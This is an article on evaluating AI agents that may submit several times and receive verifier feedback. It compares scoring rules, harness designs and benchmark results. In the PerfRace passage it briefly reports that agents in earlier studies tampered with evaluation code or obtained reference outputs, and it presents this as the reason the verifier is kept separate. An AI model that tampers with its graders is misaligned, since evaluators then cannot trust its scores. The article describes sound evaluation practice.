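# Repeated submission with per-criterion feedback in evaluations of AI agents

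## How an agent is graded over several submissions

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a shell or a file editor. Evaluators usually give agents a batch of tasks, accept one answer per task and count the answers that pass. Some evaluations instead let the agent submit a new version after a failed answer. The agent is told that the answer failed and perhaps which requirements it missed, and sometimes receives a hint. People use coding assistants in much the same way, objecting to part of a result and asking for a revision. A test that accepts only one answer per task can't measure how well an agent handles such feedback. However, when agents can resubmit, the grader's feedback influences the work that the grader then scores.

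### One run from start to finish

Suppose the task is to turn a shop's raw order records into a customer report. The report must meet five requirements:

- **A**: the file has the required columns.
- **B**: each customer has exactly one row.
- **C**: the rows stand in alphabetical order.
- **D**: dates take the form year-month-day.
- **E**: the amounts add up to the shop's takings after refunds.

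A *criterion* is a requirement that gets its own check, and a list of criteria is a rubric or checklist. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long written policies, each task has 3 to 27 criteria. Each criterion pairs a plain-language requirement with a small Python function that inspects the agent's finished files and returns pass or fail with a diagnosis. Essays and legal arguments are harder to check with code, so *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had a language model answer yes or no to each checklist item, with about ten items per problem. The *verifier* is the program, test suite or model that does the checking. The *harness* is the software that runs the agent, passes it the task and the tools, collects its answers and returns messages.

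The agent begins the run by working locally. It reads the order records, writes a script, runs it, fixes a crash and looks at the output. Grading starts only when the agent makes a *submission*, meaning that it hands a candidate answer to the verifier. Harnesses generally require an explicit act to submit. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the guide to a standard agent in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes a special submit tool. One reason for the tool is that models sometimes stop calling tools by accident, and a harness that treated this as a submission would grade unfinished work. *Zero2Repo* (2026), where agents build whole software projects from nothing, uses a marker file for the same purpose, so a program that exits cleanly without the marker has not made a submission.

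Next, the harness takes a snapshot of the files and moves it somewhere the agent can't reach. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PerfRace, a benchmark in which agents speed up real software. Its harness evaluates the snapshot in a separate container and keeps the verifier's code and held-out test data out of the agent's workspace, because agents in earlier studies had tampered with evaluation code or gained access to the reference outputs. Copying the files can also expose honest mistakes. *Zero2Repo* moves the workspace into a fresh container without a network connection and adds the hidden tests there. Anything the agent installed outside the workspace stays behind, so a program that ran before the move may no longer run.

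The verifier now checks the report. Submission 1 passes A, B and C and fails D and E, and the harness returns a message. Such messages vary widely in how much they reveal. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, told models in their coding tasks only that the solution had failed the hidden tests, and asked them to revise it. Per-criterion feedback names the requirements that failed, and a *hint* goes further and points to a cause or a repair. Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, had a second model with access to a reference solution write the hints. They asked for minimal hints, but a sample hint gives the file to change, the library function to call and the exact name of the dataset to load. The message in the shop example reveals less. It lists D and E as failed and adds a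 hint that the dates in D still have the day first, as in the source records.

Submission 2 corrects the dates and passes A, B, C and D. The second message lists only E, with no hint. The agent finds the refunds it had ignored and appends each one to the end of the file as an extra row with a negative amount. The sum is now correct, so submission 3 passes E. But it fails B because every customer with a refund has two rows, and it fails C because the new rows are out of order.

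| | Message the agent had received | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission 1 | none | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Submission 2 | D and E failed, with a hint on D | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Submission 3 | E failed | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |

A revision that breaks something an earlier submission got right is a *regression*. Yen and colleagues found revisions that addressed every point in the feedback but still failed because they broke a criterion that had passed before. In the example here, the agent was allowed three submissions, its *submission budget*, and has used them all. Every criterion passed at some point, but no submission passed all five, and the last report is worse than the one before it. The scoring rule determines whether the run is scored as a failure, as three fifths or as four fifths.

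### What carries over, and what ends a run

Three submissions with feedback are not three separate tries. In the notation of Yen and colleagues, the model draws submission $t$ from the distribution

$$Y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, H_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the task and $H_{t-1}$ is the history, that is, all earlier submissions with the feedback on each. An independent try would depend on $x$ alone. So the loop works only through what the harness puts into $H$, and harnesses differ here. Yen and colleagues normally showed the model every earlier attempt in full. When they replaced those attempts with a summary, success hardly moved in coding but fell by 14.4 percentage points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. *AdaPRA* (2026), a system for data-science agents, splits things another way. It wipes the model's context between attempts but keeps the workspace, with its notes, trained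 models and old submissions, and hands over summaries that the agent wrote itself. Two evaluations can therefore have the same budget and send the same messages and still not be the same test.

Limits on submissions also vary widely. The agent in UK AISI's guide gets one attempt unless the evaluator sets a higher number. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a set of hacking puzzles, ends a run after three wrong answers by default, and Lee and colleagues stopped at five turns. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, set the cap at 999, so in practice the token budget is the limit. PerfRace limits time instead. An agent may submit whenever it likes, but the verifier's running time counts against the agent's allowance, so asking for feedback leaves less time for the task.

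A run may also end before the budget is used up. Yen and colleagues stopped at the first fully correct submission, as did McFadyen and colleagues in the condition with feedback. The agent may also decide that it has finished. Lee and colleagues left that decision to the model when it had to revise without feedback, and a model that can't tell a good answer from a bad one may well stop too early or keep revising without benefit. In other cases, the harness ends the run. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a judging model found three consecutive submissions equivalent in meaning, and *EvalBuilder* (2026), in which agents construct benchmarks, stops by default after three rounds without improvement. When an agent is logged as having "given up", it is therefore worth checking whether the harness ended the run.

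### Own checks, visible tests and verifier feedback

An agent sees many passes and failures during a run, and most of them may be unrelated to the verifier. They are easily confused when all of them are called "feedback", but they carry very different information about the score.

**Checks the agent runs itself** come from its own reading of the task, so if it has misunderstood the task, the checks will probably be wrong in the same way. *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such checks. The agent receives a prose description of a device, writes the control software and its own tests, runs both in simulation and decides when to submit. In the easiest task, a pump must switch on when a tank's level is below 30, switch off when it is above 80 and otherwise stay as it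 was. An agent can test a level below 30 and one above 80, see both tests pass, and never notice that its program does the wrong thing in between.

**Visible tests** come from the evaluators, and the agent can run them as often as it likes. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight hours to make scientific programs faster. A public test rebuilds the program, runs it on a few inputs (typically two) and reports whether the output is correct and how long the program took, or which step failed. After the agent's run, a private verifier does the same on typically four inputs, and only its result sets the score. By then the agent has learned a lot from the public test, which is a fairly close stand-in for the verifier. In most tasks the private inputs include the public ones, along with others that are often larger or newly randomized.

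**Verifier feedback** comes from the check that sets the score. García-Carrasco and colleagues compared agents that received only a pass or fail from the hidden evaluator, agents that received a detailed account of what went wrong, and agents that had to rely on their own checks. They regard performance with the detailed feedback as an upper bound on repair under rich supervision. A model that succeeds only with detailed feedback can fix an error that is pointed out to it, but may not have been able to find the error alone.

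In the shop example, the agent checks its own work by opening the report and counting the customers. A sample month with a finished report to compare against would be a visible test. The message "E failed" is verifier feedback.

The speedup an agent sees comes from the scoring verifier in PerfRace but not in Accelerate Bench, although the two look nearly identical from outside. In both, the agent edits a program, calls a test, sees a speedup and edits again. An agent can also have its submissions rejected many times without learning whether any of its answers are right. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) describes a harness that returns submissions with missing files or a malformed structure until they are valid.

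### From online judges to checklists

Programming contests used repeated submission with feedback long before language models existed. On sites such as Codeforces, an online judge runs a contestant's program against private tests and returns a short verdict, such as "wrong answer" or "too slow", and the contestant tries again. Even strong competitors need these retries. *ICPC-Eval* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) make an average of 1.95 submissions for each problem they solve.

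In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) applied the loop to language-model agents, more to improve them than to measure them. After a failed trial, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and it starts the next trial with its last few reflections in context. Agents completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks within 12 trials, with a simple rule, not the official grader, deciding when they should reflect. On trivia-style questions, the agent did receive the grader's verdict between trials. For code, Shinn and colleagues were stricter and used tests that the model had written. They objected that earlier systems were ineligible for pass@1, the usual measure of success at the first attempt, because they repaired programs against the true tests.

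MINT, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, evaluates how well models interact over several turns with tools and feedback in ordinary language. Yen and colleagues point out that success in this type of evaluation depends on planning, tool use and keeping track of the situation as well as on using feedback, so the score doesn't isolate any of these abilities.

In 2025, Xu and colleagues introduced a benchmark of 118 contest problems and a metric called Refine@K. It measures whether a model solves a problem within K attempts when it can see its previous program and the feedback on it. The feedback depends on how the program failed. The model sees the full compiler message if the program didn't compile, the wrong output next to the expected one if it failed a sample case, and only the type of error if it failed a hidden case. The best model, o3-mini High, solved 28.8% of the problems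 within five attempts.

Lee and colleagues did the same for checklists, with 1,000 problems from law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro, revising without feedback, gained 1.8 points over five turns and reached 31.3. Claude Opus 4.1, when told which checklist items it had failed, gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4. Most of the large models passed 90 with this feedback and few improved much without it, so the contrast doesn't depend on comparing these two particular models.

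Claude Opus 4.1's rise from below 20 to 98.4 is hard to interpret because the grader's feedback helped produce the final score. Perhaps the model could have reasoned its way to nearly everything on the checklist but had not guessed what the examiners wanted. It may instead be good at carrying out corrections, which is worth knowing but is a different skill. Or the list of failed items may have amounted to a list of the missing answers. Rontogiannis and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and conclude that single-turn tests severely underestimate what models can do. The objection in *Reflexion* weighs against this reading, at least if the result is treated as a first-attempt score. The same doubt applies to criterion D in the shop's report, which passed only after a hint about the dates.

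## Which score to report: first, last, best or solved within K

The three reports from the shop's run passed three, four and three of the five criteria. An evaluator who wants one result for the whole run has at least six to choose from.

| Score | What counts | The shop's run |
|---|---|---|
| First submission | the first answer the verifier receives | 60 |
| Last submission | the last answer the verifier receives | 60 |
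| Best attempt | the highest-scoring single submission | 80 |
| Final delivery | the files the agent leaves behind at the end | 60, or 80 if it puts submission 2 back |
| Pooled criteria | every criterion that at least one submission passed | 100 |
| Solved within three tries | whether any one submission passed everything | no |

The agent repaired D and E but broke B and C, so its first and last scores are equal, and an evaluator who looks only at the change would record no improvement. The pooled score overstates the result, since it gives full marks even though no single report met every criterion.

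To see how the best and pooled scores come apart, let $z_{t,c}$ be 1 if submission $t$ passes criterion $c$ and 0 otherwise, with $n$ criteria in total. Then

$$\text{best} = \max_t \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} z_{t,c}, \qquad \text{pooled} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \max_t z_{t,c}.$$

The pooled score can take each criterion from a different submission, so it is never the lower of the two.

One major programming contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), combines a contestant's best scores from different submissions. Its 2026 rules allow up to 50 submissions per task, report the score on each subtask after every submission, and add up the contestant's best score on each subtask. In the example the rules give, one program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and another earns 0 and 40. The contestant receives 70, although neither program earned more than 40. This is reasonable in a contest,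 where the jury wants to know which parts of a problem the contestant can solve, but a customer needs one program that works.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) applies the same rule to AI on the 2026 olympiad problems. The expected score rose from 240.49 to 385.46 after four rounds of review by an AI judge, above the gold-medal cutoff of 361.12. The 385.46 isn't the score of any one set of finished programs, but the comparison with human medallists is fair in this respect, since their scores were pooled too.

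### Who picks the best version

A best-attempt score assumes that the best version is kept, and in *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) the harness keeps it. The benchmark has 97 bioinformatics tasks made up of 662 subtasks, many of which build on earlier answers. In the mode with feedback, an answer that scores below 0.7 is returned to the agent as a failure, and the agent gets up to three attempts in all. The harness records the best attempt and restores the workspace to it before posing the next subtask, so a bad revision doesn't lower the agent's score on that subtask or on the ones that depend on it.

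Shaked and Nagisetty report scores with and without feedback separately, which is good practice. Mean scores ran from 0.43 to 0.57 without feedback and from 0.54 to 0.67 with it, and every combination of model and harness gained between 0.09 and 0.13. A retry can't lower the recorded score, so it isn't surprising that they all gained. The size of the gain is more informative, as is the share of subtasks that reached the 0.7 threshold. That share was 15 to 24% on the first attempt and 22 to 34% within three attempts, excluding multiple-choice subtasks, where agents tended to guess their way through the options. An evaluator could describe the strongest agents as about two thirds successful by averaging partial credit, or as about one third successful by counting the subtasks that reached the threshold.

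Other harnesses leave the choice of version to the agent. *EvalBuilder* gives the agent a closing round to review its saved iterations, then grades whatever it hands in, even if an earlier snapshot scored higher. The harness in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) logs a score at every submission, but it warns agents to keep their best version in place because the verifier will grade that version at the end. In *WildRoadBench* (2026), where agents build systems that find road damage in aerial photographs, the agent may submit up to five times and sees only a number each time. The official score comes from the record of submissions, not from what the agent leaves in its workspace.

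A user who has no verifier depends on the agent's skill at picking the right version. Picking is harder when the agent has no scores. In *BlenderFaceBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to model a human head in 3D from a single image. They could render the head from any angle but never received a score, and the script on disk at the end was the answer. An agent that tried a risky change had to judge from the renders whether to keep it.

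An unreliable verifier also inflates best-attempt scores, as well as any score that counts a task as solved once a single submission passes. Suppose a judging model passes a borderline essay 30% of the time. If the agent submits the same essay five times and each judgment is independent, the chance of at least one pass is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. The IOI has a partial remedy for programs that behave unpredictably. The organizers may evaluate a submission again, and the latest evaluation replaces the earlier one.

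### Pass@K and Seq@K

Many benchmarks have no partial credit, so the natural question is whether the agent solved the task within $K$ tries. There are two versions of this score. Pass@K gives the model $K$ independent tries, each starting from the task alone. Seq@K, the measure that Yen and colleagues propose, shows each new try the earlier ones and the feedback on them. Let $V_i(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ passes task $i$ and 0 otherwise. For $N$ tasks, both scores have the same form,

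$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le t\le K} V_i(Y_{i,t})\right],$$

and they differ only in the distribution that the answers come from, which is $\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)$ for Pass@K and, with the history included, $\pi(\cdot\mid x_i,H_{i,t-1})$ for Seq@K.

If a single independent try solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, the chance of solving it within $K$ tries is $1-(1-p_i)^K$. With $p_i=0.2$ and five tries, that is 67%. For sequential tries, let $q_{i,t}$ be the chance that try $t$ passes given that all earlier ones failed. The chance of success becomes

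$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{K}(1-q_{i,t}).$$

Suppose the agent gets five tries and the first has a 20% chance of success. If feedback raises the chance on each later try to 50%, the agent solves the task 95% of the time. If seeing its old answer makes the agent stick to it, so that each later try has only a 5% chance, it solves the task 35% of the time, compared with 67% if it started afresh on every try. Seq@K can therefore be higher or lower than Pass@K.

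*CP-Agent* (2026) recommends a similar measure, Refine@K, as a test of whether a model can use feedback to correct mistakes rather than get lucky with another sample. Refine@K can't separate the two on its own, because an agent that ignores all feedback still gets $K$ tries, and some will succeed. Separating them requires a comparison with runs that have the same number of tries but no feedback, which McFadyen and colleagues made at the UK AI Security Institute.

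Seq@K also has no definite value until the evaluator says what the feedback contains. Yen and colleagues distinguish three modes: a bare verdict, the verifier's own diagnostics, and a critique that a language model writes. They treat Seq@K as a family of measures with one member for each mode. On HumanEval Pro, a set of Python tasks in which one function builds on another, the same four models with the same five tries solved these shares of the tasks:

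| Model | Pass@5 (%) | Seq@5, verdict only (%) | Seq@5, failed tests shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |

In the last column, the model saw up to two failed tests, usually with the function call, the expected output and what its program had returned. Gemini 3 Flash ranks last with independent tries, third when given only a verdict and second when shown the failed tests. "Gemini's Seq@5 on HumanEval Pro" could refer to either 33.3% or 89.2%.

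### Does feedback change which model looks best?

Yen and colleagues ran 16 models on seven benchmarks. These cover instruction following (AdvancedIF), medical conversations (HealthBench), research reports (ResearchRubrics), two parts of a benchmark on learning from supplied material (CLBench), and two sets of coding tasks (MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro). They ran ten of the models on AdvancedIF but only four on each coding set. For the main coding comparisons, they removed 15 tasks whose tests call a function that the prompt never names, because feedback can reveal the missing name.

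Switching from Pass@5 to Seq@5 narrowed the gap between the best and worst models on AdvancedIF from 33.3 points to 6.7, but widened it on HumanEval Pro from 10.8 to 51.7. On AdvancedIF, Sonnet 4.6 moved from last place to a tie for first.

The AdvancedIF result is weaker than it looks. The comparison used 30 tasks and seven models, and the feedback gave the verdict on every rubric item. With that feedback, four models solved all 30 tasks and the worst solved 28, so the remaining gap of 6.7 points is two tasks. Scores this close to the maximum can't show which model uses feedback best, although the 95% interval for the change in the gap, from −43.3 to −3.3 points, excludes zero. Scores on HumanEval Pro were further from the maximum, and the gap widened there, with an interval for the widening of 12.5 to 52.5 points. The gap also widened on MBPP Pro, by 12.6 points, but that interval includes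 zero.

These differences matter to someone who has to choose a model. Yen and colleagues simulated the choice by scoring the four coding models on ten tasks, picking the winner, and testing it on other tasks, where it had five tries and was shown the tests it failed. On HumanEval Pro, the model picked by Pass@5 solved 70.8% of the new tasks on average, and the one picked by Seq@3 solved 96.8%. On MBPP Pro, the figures were 90.2% and 98.4%. Seq@3's advantage is unsurprising, because it is a shorter version of the final test and Pass@5 is a different exercise. Seq@3 also cost about the same as Pass@5 on MBPP Pro and about a fifth less on HumanEval Pro, which removes the main objection to using it.

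Yen and colleagues also argue that Seq@K measures a different ability from Pass@K. Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, final scores on the two measures had a rank correlation of +0.68. But both measures begin with the same kind of first try, so they subtracted the first-try score and compared the gains from tries two to five. The correlation between these gains was −0.08. They conclude that a model's gain from more independent samples is a poor predictor of its gain from feedback.

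A correlation of −0.08 is poor evidence for this conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31, which leaves room for a moderate correlation in either direction. It also assumes that the 26 pairs are independent, even though the same models and benchmarks recur. Eleven pairs gained nothing from independent tries, all of them on benchmarks where a single try almost never succeeds, so much of the ranking consists of ties. For each pair, Yen and colleagues used the most successful feedback setup that gave more than a bare verdict, and they chose it on the same tasks that supplied the score. They acknowledge that this makes the Seq@5 values optimistic. Because the setup could differ between pairs, the gains of different models may also reflect different kinds of feedback.

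There is a simpler problem as well, which is that the first score caps the gain. On AdvancedIF, Sonnet 4.6 rose from 40.0 to 100 and Qwen3.6 27B from 66.7 to 100. Sonnet's gain is almost twice as large, but both models went on to solve every task they had failed at first. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, adjust for this by dividing the gain by the room that was left:

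$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{acc@}K-\text{acc@}1}{1-\text{acc@}1},$$

where acc@K is the share of tasks solved within $K$ attempts. By this measure Sonnet and Qwen both score 1, and all seven models on AdvancedIF lie between 0.89 and 1.

Cupiał and colleagues provide better support for the idea of two abilities. They gave 13 open-weight models up to ten attempts at problems in mathematics, programming, linguistics and visual patterns, with comments from a second model after each failure. Models with similar first-try accuracy could have very different normalized gains. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma4-31B on three of the four problem sets, but Gemma usually gained much more and finished higher. The HumanEval Pro table also supports this idea. Qwen3 Coder Flash beat Gemini 3 Flash with independent tries but solved about half as many tasks once both saw the failed tests. The 26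 pairs used to calculate the −0.08 don't include the coding results.

Normalized gain is hard to compare between strong and weak models. A strong model fails only the harder tasks on its first try, while a weak model also fails easy ones, so recovering half of the failures is a bigger achievement for the strong model. Reports of normalized gain also need to state the baseline. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for 3D heads but measure from the average face they give the agent at the start, so their gain includes the agent's progress from that face to its own first version.

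### GameAtlas: first submission against final delivery

*GameAtlas* (2026), a benchmark from the AllSpark team, reports two of these scores for each of 17 recent models. Its 91 tasks come from eight stages of game development. In one type of task, the agent receives a furnished 3D room and a picture of it, and must work out the position and lens of the camera that took it. In others, it rebuilds an object from ten views or animates a character to match a reference clip. Programs score each result from 0 to 100 without a judging model.

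In GameAtlas, agents typically have four hours and no direct internet access. They can render and inspect their own work freely. On 89 of the tasks, they can also submit up to five times to hidden tests, which are kept separate from the workspace. The other two tasks each have four stages that share six submissions. After each submission, the agent learns how many it has left and receives "task-specific" feedback. GameAtlas doesn't specify whether this feedback includes a total score, a score for each component or a measurement of the error. When the run ends, the verifier scores the files in the workspace afresh, regardless of earlier submissions.

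The winner depends on the score. These are weighted means, in which each four-stage task counts four times, from a protocol of three runs per model:

| Model | First submission | Final delivery | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 55.95 | 69.10 | 13.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 54.48 | 68.17 | 13.69 | 0.30 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 60.25 | 63.87 | 3.62 | 0.09 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 24.68 | 45.38 | 20.70 | 0.27 |

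Gemini-4-Argon leads GPT-6-Astra by 4.30 points at first submission and trails it by 5.23 at delivery. The standard deviation between runs was below 2 points for both models at both stages, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Argon's higher starting point doesn't explain it either, because Astra closed 30% of the distance to a perfect score and Argon closed 9% (last column, calculated here from the two means with 100 as the ceiling). Gemini-3.8-Flash made the largest raw gain of all 17 models but closed a slightly smaller share of that distance than Astra and Sol.

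Agents do much of their work before they first submit. By then the median agent had made 74 tool calls and looked at 17.5 images, compared with 134.5 calls and 27 images over the whole task. The first-submission score depends partly on when an agent chooses to submit, because an agent that submits early to get feedback will have a lower first score and a larger gain than one that polishes its work first. The gain also includes the effects of everything the agent did after the first submission, such as local checks and extra hours of work. GameAtlas has no condition in which agents continue without feedback, so it can't show how much of Astra's 13-point gain came from the verifier's messages.

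The gain also depends on the task. All 17 models improved on average at both recovering cameras and rebuilding objects, but the median gain was 13.97 points for cameras and 5.10 for objects. Among runs that started between 25 and 50 points, 65.0% of the camera runs improved by more than 20 points, compared with 4.6% of the object runs. GameAtlas offers a plausible reason: one adjustment to a camera can align many points in the picture, but smoothing the side of a model fish doesn't correct its head or fins. A model's overall gain therefore depends partly on the benchmark's mix of tasks.

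GameAtlas also shows how often the last submission's score would have understated the work an agent delivered. It covers 418 runs in which Astra, Kimi-K3.1-Pro or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 used all five submissions. In 80 of them, the fifth submission scored more than one point below an earlier peak. In 79 of those 80, the agent delivered work that scored within 0.01 points of the peak or higher. GPT-6.1-Sol also went back to an earlier version on a task that required a simpler mesh of a cabinet. It saved its third version, which scored 89.3, and then experimented with the drawers and back panel. Its fifth version scored 80.8, so it restored the saved one.

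In about a fifth of these runs, the last submission was an experiment that the agent later discarded. Scoring it would have penalized the agent for exploring on its final try. The 79 cases also suggest that the feedback let agents tell which version had scored higher, although GameAtlas doesn't say so. It's unclear how far the result extends to other models, since the count covers only three of the 17 and only runs that used the full budget. The final scoring is a separate step, but it applies the same criteria that produced the feedback. It confirms that the agent kept its best version, but it isn't a held-out check of qualities the verifier doesn't measure.

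### What a report has to state

To interpret a score from repeated submission, a reader needs to know the budget, what the feedback contained, the stopping rule, what history the agent could see, and which submission counts. Three of the evaluations above differ on nearly all of these.

| | *GameAtlas* | Shaked and Nagisetty, with feedback | Yen and colleagues, coding with failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
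| Budget | five submissions on most tasks | three attempts per subtask | five attempts |
| Feedback | "task-specific" | answer returned as a failure | up to two failed tests |
| Stops when | the agent finishes or time runs out | an answer scores 0.7, or attempts run out | an answer passes, or attempts run out |
| History | workspace carries over | one continuous session | all earlier attempts and feedback |
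| What counts | files left at the end | best attempt | any attempt that passes |

The same problem arises in research on automatic program repair. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair*, examined ten experimental setups from seven studies, all using one of two well-known collections of software bugs. Some setups gave the system the bug's location, while others required it to search. Six returned test results or other tool output that the system could use in its next step. Two systems evaluated on the same benchmark with the same final tests may therefore have performed quite different tasks. Dai and colleagues conclude that such scores can be used to compare complete systems, but that claims about the underlying models need matched conditions or a controlled experiment.

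They propose a machine-readable record to accompany each result. It covers what the system knew at the start, which tools it could use, what information it got back during the run, which tests stayed hidden until the end, and the limits on samples, tokens, time and money. For feedback, they ask how fine-grained it was, which tests the agent could identify, how many rounds it had, and whether the messages came from public or hidden tests. They record anything a study doesn't report as "unclear" rather than assuming a default. In six of the ten setups, they couldn't establish what the system was allowed to read in its workspace, and in four they found no stated common limit on resources. They had picked only studies that reported at least a minimum of detail, so reporting in the rest of the field may be worse.

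Reporting the number of attempts scored isn't quite enough, because agents may plan around the number they expect. Yen and colleagues' standard coding prompt told the model which attempt it was on and how many it had. Their Seq@3 scores come from the first three attempts of runs in which the model expected five, and they caution that a model told it had only three might behave differently.

**Stopping rule.** If the harness stops at the first full pass, the agent can't spoil a task it has already solved. A lower threshold can stop an agent before it reaches its best score. Shaked and Nagisetty's harness moves on once an answer scores 0.7, so an agent that reaches 0.75 on its first attempt can't improve it, while one that starts at 0.65 may end up at 1. UK AISI's standard agent retries after any submission that scores below 1.0, but evaluators can change how the task's grades are converted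 to that score and what message the agent receives after a failure.

**History.** Reports often leave out how the history was handled. The best evidence that this matters is Yen and colleagues' test of summarized histories, which matched 2,520 pairs of runs on the same task with the same model, feedback, grader and budget. Besides the large drop on HealthBench, summarizing the history lowered scores by 7.2 points on ResearchRubrics and 6.1 on the part of CLBench that tests domain knowledge, but by only 0.5 on AdvancedIF.

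AdvancedIF doesn't fit well with the idea that summaries do harm when the answer is a long text because the model then has to rewrite passages that had already satisfied the grader. Its answers are also prose that has to meet a list of requirements. The HealthBench and CLBench figures come from two models each, so the drop may differ in size for others. Cupiał and colleagues varied the visible history from one to five earlier turns and found that a longer history helped only for some tasks and models.

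The log of a run can also contain messages that the agent could no longer see. UK AISI's software can compact a long conversation, for instance by summarizing it, so that it fits into the model's context window. Compaction changes only the model's input, and the stored history keeps every message. The verifier's first message may therefore appear in full in the log, although the model no longer had it when it wrote its last submission.

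## Separating the effect of feedback from the effect of another try

A gain such as GPT-6-Astra's 13 points on GameAtlas combines any effect of the feedback with the effect of trying again. Even without feedback, an agent may spot a mistake when it rereads its work, or its second guess may happen to be right.

To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs a second group of runs in which the agent can submit just as often but never learns whether an answer was right. Let $S_1$ be the average score of first submissions, $R_K$ the score after $K$ submissions without any information about correctness, and $F_K$ the score after $K$ submissions with feedback. Then

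$$\underbrace{F_K-S_1}_{\text{total gain}}=\underbrace{(R_K-S_1)}_{\text{retry gain}}+\underbrace{(F_K-R_K)}_{\text{feedback gain}}.$$

Suppose agents solve 40% of tasks at the first submission, 52% within five submissions without feedback, and 60% within five submissions with feedback. Of the 20-point total gain, 12 points come from retrying and 8 from the feedback. An evaluator who tested the agents only with feedback might attribute all 20 points to it.

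The equation holds for any values, so the difficulty is measuring $R_K$ fairly. Either part can be negative. For example, if only the last submission counts, an agent that replaces right answers with wrong ones can have a negative retry gain.

### What a fair comparison needs

A full experiment has three arms, meaning three groups of runs on the same tasks:

- **Independent tries:** the agent starts afresh each time and sees nothing of its earlier work. This is the setting that Pass@K measures.
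- **Revision with a receipt:** the agent sees its earlier submissions and gets the same message whether they were right or wrong.
- **Revision with feedback:** the agent sees its earlier submissions and what the verifier found.

The feedback gain is the difference between the last two arms. The difference between the first two shows whether an agent's earlier work helps it or keeps it stuck on a bad approach.

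The receipt arm can easily reveal information by accident. Many harnesses stop a run at the first correct submission, so an agent that knows this rule can infer from any request for another answer that its last one failed. A receipt arm therefore has to continue after correct answers too.

The arms should also match in both the number of tries and the amount of computation. In *DeFAb*, Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026) plan a test in which models revise small biological theories by adding exceptions to their rules. Both arms will make one proposal and one revision, with equal limits on calls and output, but only one will see the verifier's account of what the proposal changed. Cooper and colleagues point out that a second attempt may help even without new information, and that equal limits don't guarantee equal computation, so they will record the tokens and time each arm uses. They haven't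 run the test yet. Shaked and Nagisetty's comparison on OmicsBench lacks this kind of control because its agents got no second attempt without feedback.

### The AI Security Institute study

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran the second and third arms with six models, three generations each of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (short-answer questions from experts in many fields), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) and the hard part of HealthBench. Each model made five runs per task in each arm, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

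Agents could submit up to 999 times, within budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. In the arm without feedback, the only reply was "Your answer has been saved", and the run continued even if the answer was right. In the other arm, the agent learned whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, where answers earn partial credit, it learned how many points it had scored and how many were available. Agents in both arms also received the same prompt to consider whether their approach was likely to be right, then either refine the answer or try something substantially different. The retry gain therefore includes the effect of this advice.

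The table shows how many percentage points each arm gained between the first submission and the highest level it reached. A run counts as solved once any of its submissions is correct or, for HealthBench, scores at least 0.38, the median. The last column gives odds ratios, converted here from the coefficients of a regression that compares the two arms on the same tasks. A ratio of 1 means feedback made no difference to the odds of eventually solving a task.

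| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Difference | Odds ratio for feedback (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 15.9 | 2.19 (1.78 to 2.70) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 3.3 | 1.28 (1.14 to 1.44) |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 2.2 | 0.97 (0.70 to 1.33) |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 4.0 | 1.02 (0.86 to 1.20) |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 3.0 | 1.06 (0.92 to 1.24) |

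On four of the five benchmarks, agents made more than two thirds of the gain without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they made only 37% of it without feedback. Feedback had a statistically significant effect on success there and on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

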